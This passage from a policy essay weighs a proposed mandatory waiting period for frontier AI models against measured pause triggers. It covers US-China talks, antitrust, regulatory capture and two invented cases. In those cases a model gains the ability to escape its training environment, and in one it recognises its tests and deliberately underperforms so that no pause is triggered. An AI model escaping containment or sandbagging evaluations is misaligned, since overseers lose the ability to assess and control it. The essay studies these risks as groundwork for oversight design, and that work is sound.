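These answers make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The United States and China agreed in September on a hotline for AI incidents, but it only lets each side warn the other. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. American companies could then stop fearing each other while the harder negotiations continued.

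Under **antitrust law**, a court may treat competitors that agree to delay their products as a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main obstacles to their scheme and suggest that a third party could help avoid some of the concerns. For example, a shared auditor could notify developers so that they don't have to exchange results directly. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law requiring a waiting period would be the clearest solution, since companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

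The remaining objection is *regulatory capture*, in which companies influence the rules meant to restrain them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for developers with large legal teams would let established companies write those rules and keep others out. He also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to stop a model. Freedom Bunker reports his view that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the regulator.

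The first complaint applies less to Amodei's waiting period than to requirements for safety cases and permanent evaluators, which are more likely to favour large companies because they can afford them more easily. The wait begins only when a model advances the frontier, so it slows the leaders while a smaller company catches up. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to block most stricter state laws or to protect companies from liability, both of which a company trying to capture its regulator would probably want. Pachocki's proposal has a different weakness here, because OpenAI chose the measure, has tracked it for years and knows better than its competitors how to improve it.

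Le Pogam's question about officials is harder to answer. A fixed period with no extensions leaves officials little discretion, but it also stops them from prolonging the pause for a clearly dangerous model. If they can extend the pause or block a training run, the law should at least require them to publish their evidence and let the company appeal.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a training run takes six months, and halfway through it the model becomes able to break out of its training environment. Engineers need two months to build and test stronger isolation.

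In the first case, a test catches the ability as soon as it appears. Under a measured trigger, the developer stops for two months, resumes with working isolation and finishes in month eight. Under a 90-day waiting period alone, the developer can keep training. Even if its engineers start building the isolation immediately, the model trains for two months without it. The run ends in month six, but staff can't use the model to build its successor until month nine. The waiting period therefore allows more danger and causes a longer delay.

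A six-month pause before the run would have done little better. The engineers would have had plenty of time, but no model to test the isolation against, and they might have spent it on a different problem. The run would have finished in month 12.

In the second case, **the tests miss the ability**, perhaps because the model recognises them and deliberately does badly, so the measured trigger never starts a pause. The developer finishes in month six and can put the model to work on its successor the same day, with access to the company's code and computers.

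The waiting period can't protect the training run either, but it gives people time to discover the ability before the model starts this work. If they have a 10% chance of finding it in each week of study, they have a 19% chance of finding it within 14 days, 59% within 60 days and 74% within 90 days. If the chance is only 1% a week, because nobody knows what to look for, it is still only 12% after 90 days. A long wait with little investigation is therefore not worth much. The law also needs a rule for what happens if they find the ability on day 80. If the wait still ends on day 90, they will know about the danger but be unable to stop it.

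Stopping completely before the run would have prevented the danger in both cases, but also ruled out everything useful the model could have done.

A developer can also use both methods. If tests catch seven out of ten models like this one, three are missed. If staff then have a 10% chance each week of finding the ability in a missed model, a 90-day wait would catch about two of those three before work on their successors begins, and roughly one in ten would get through. More would probably get through in practice, because staff studying a model during the wait would use many of the same tools as the testers who had missed the ability.
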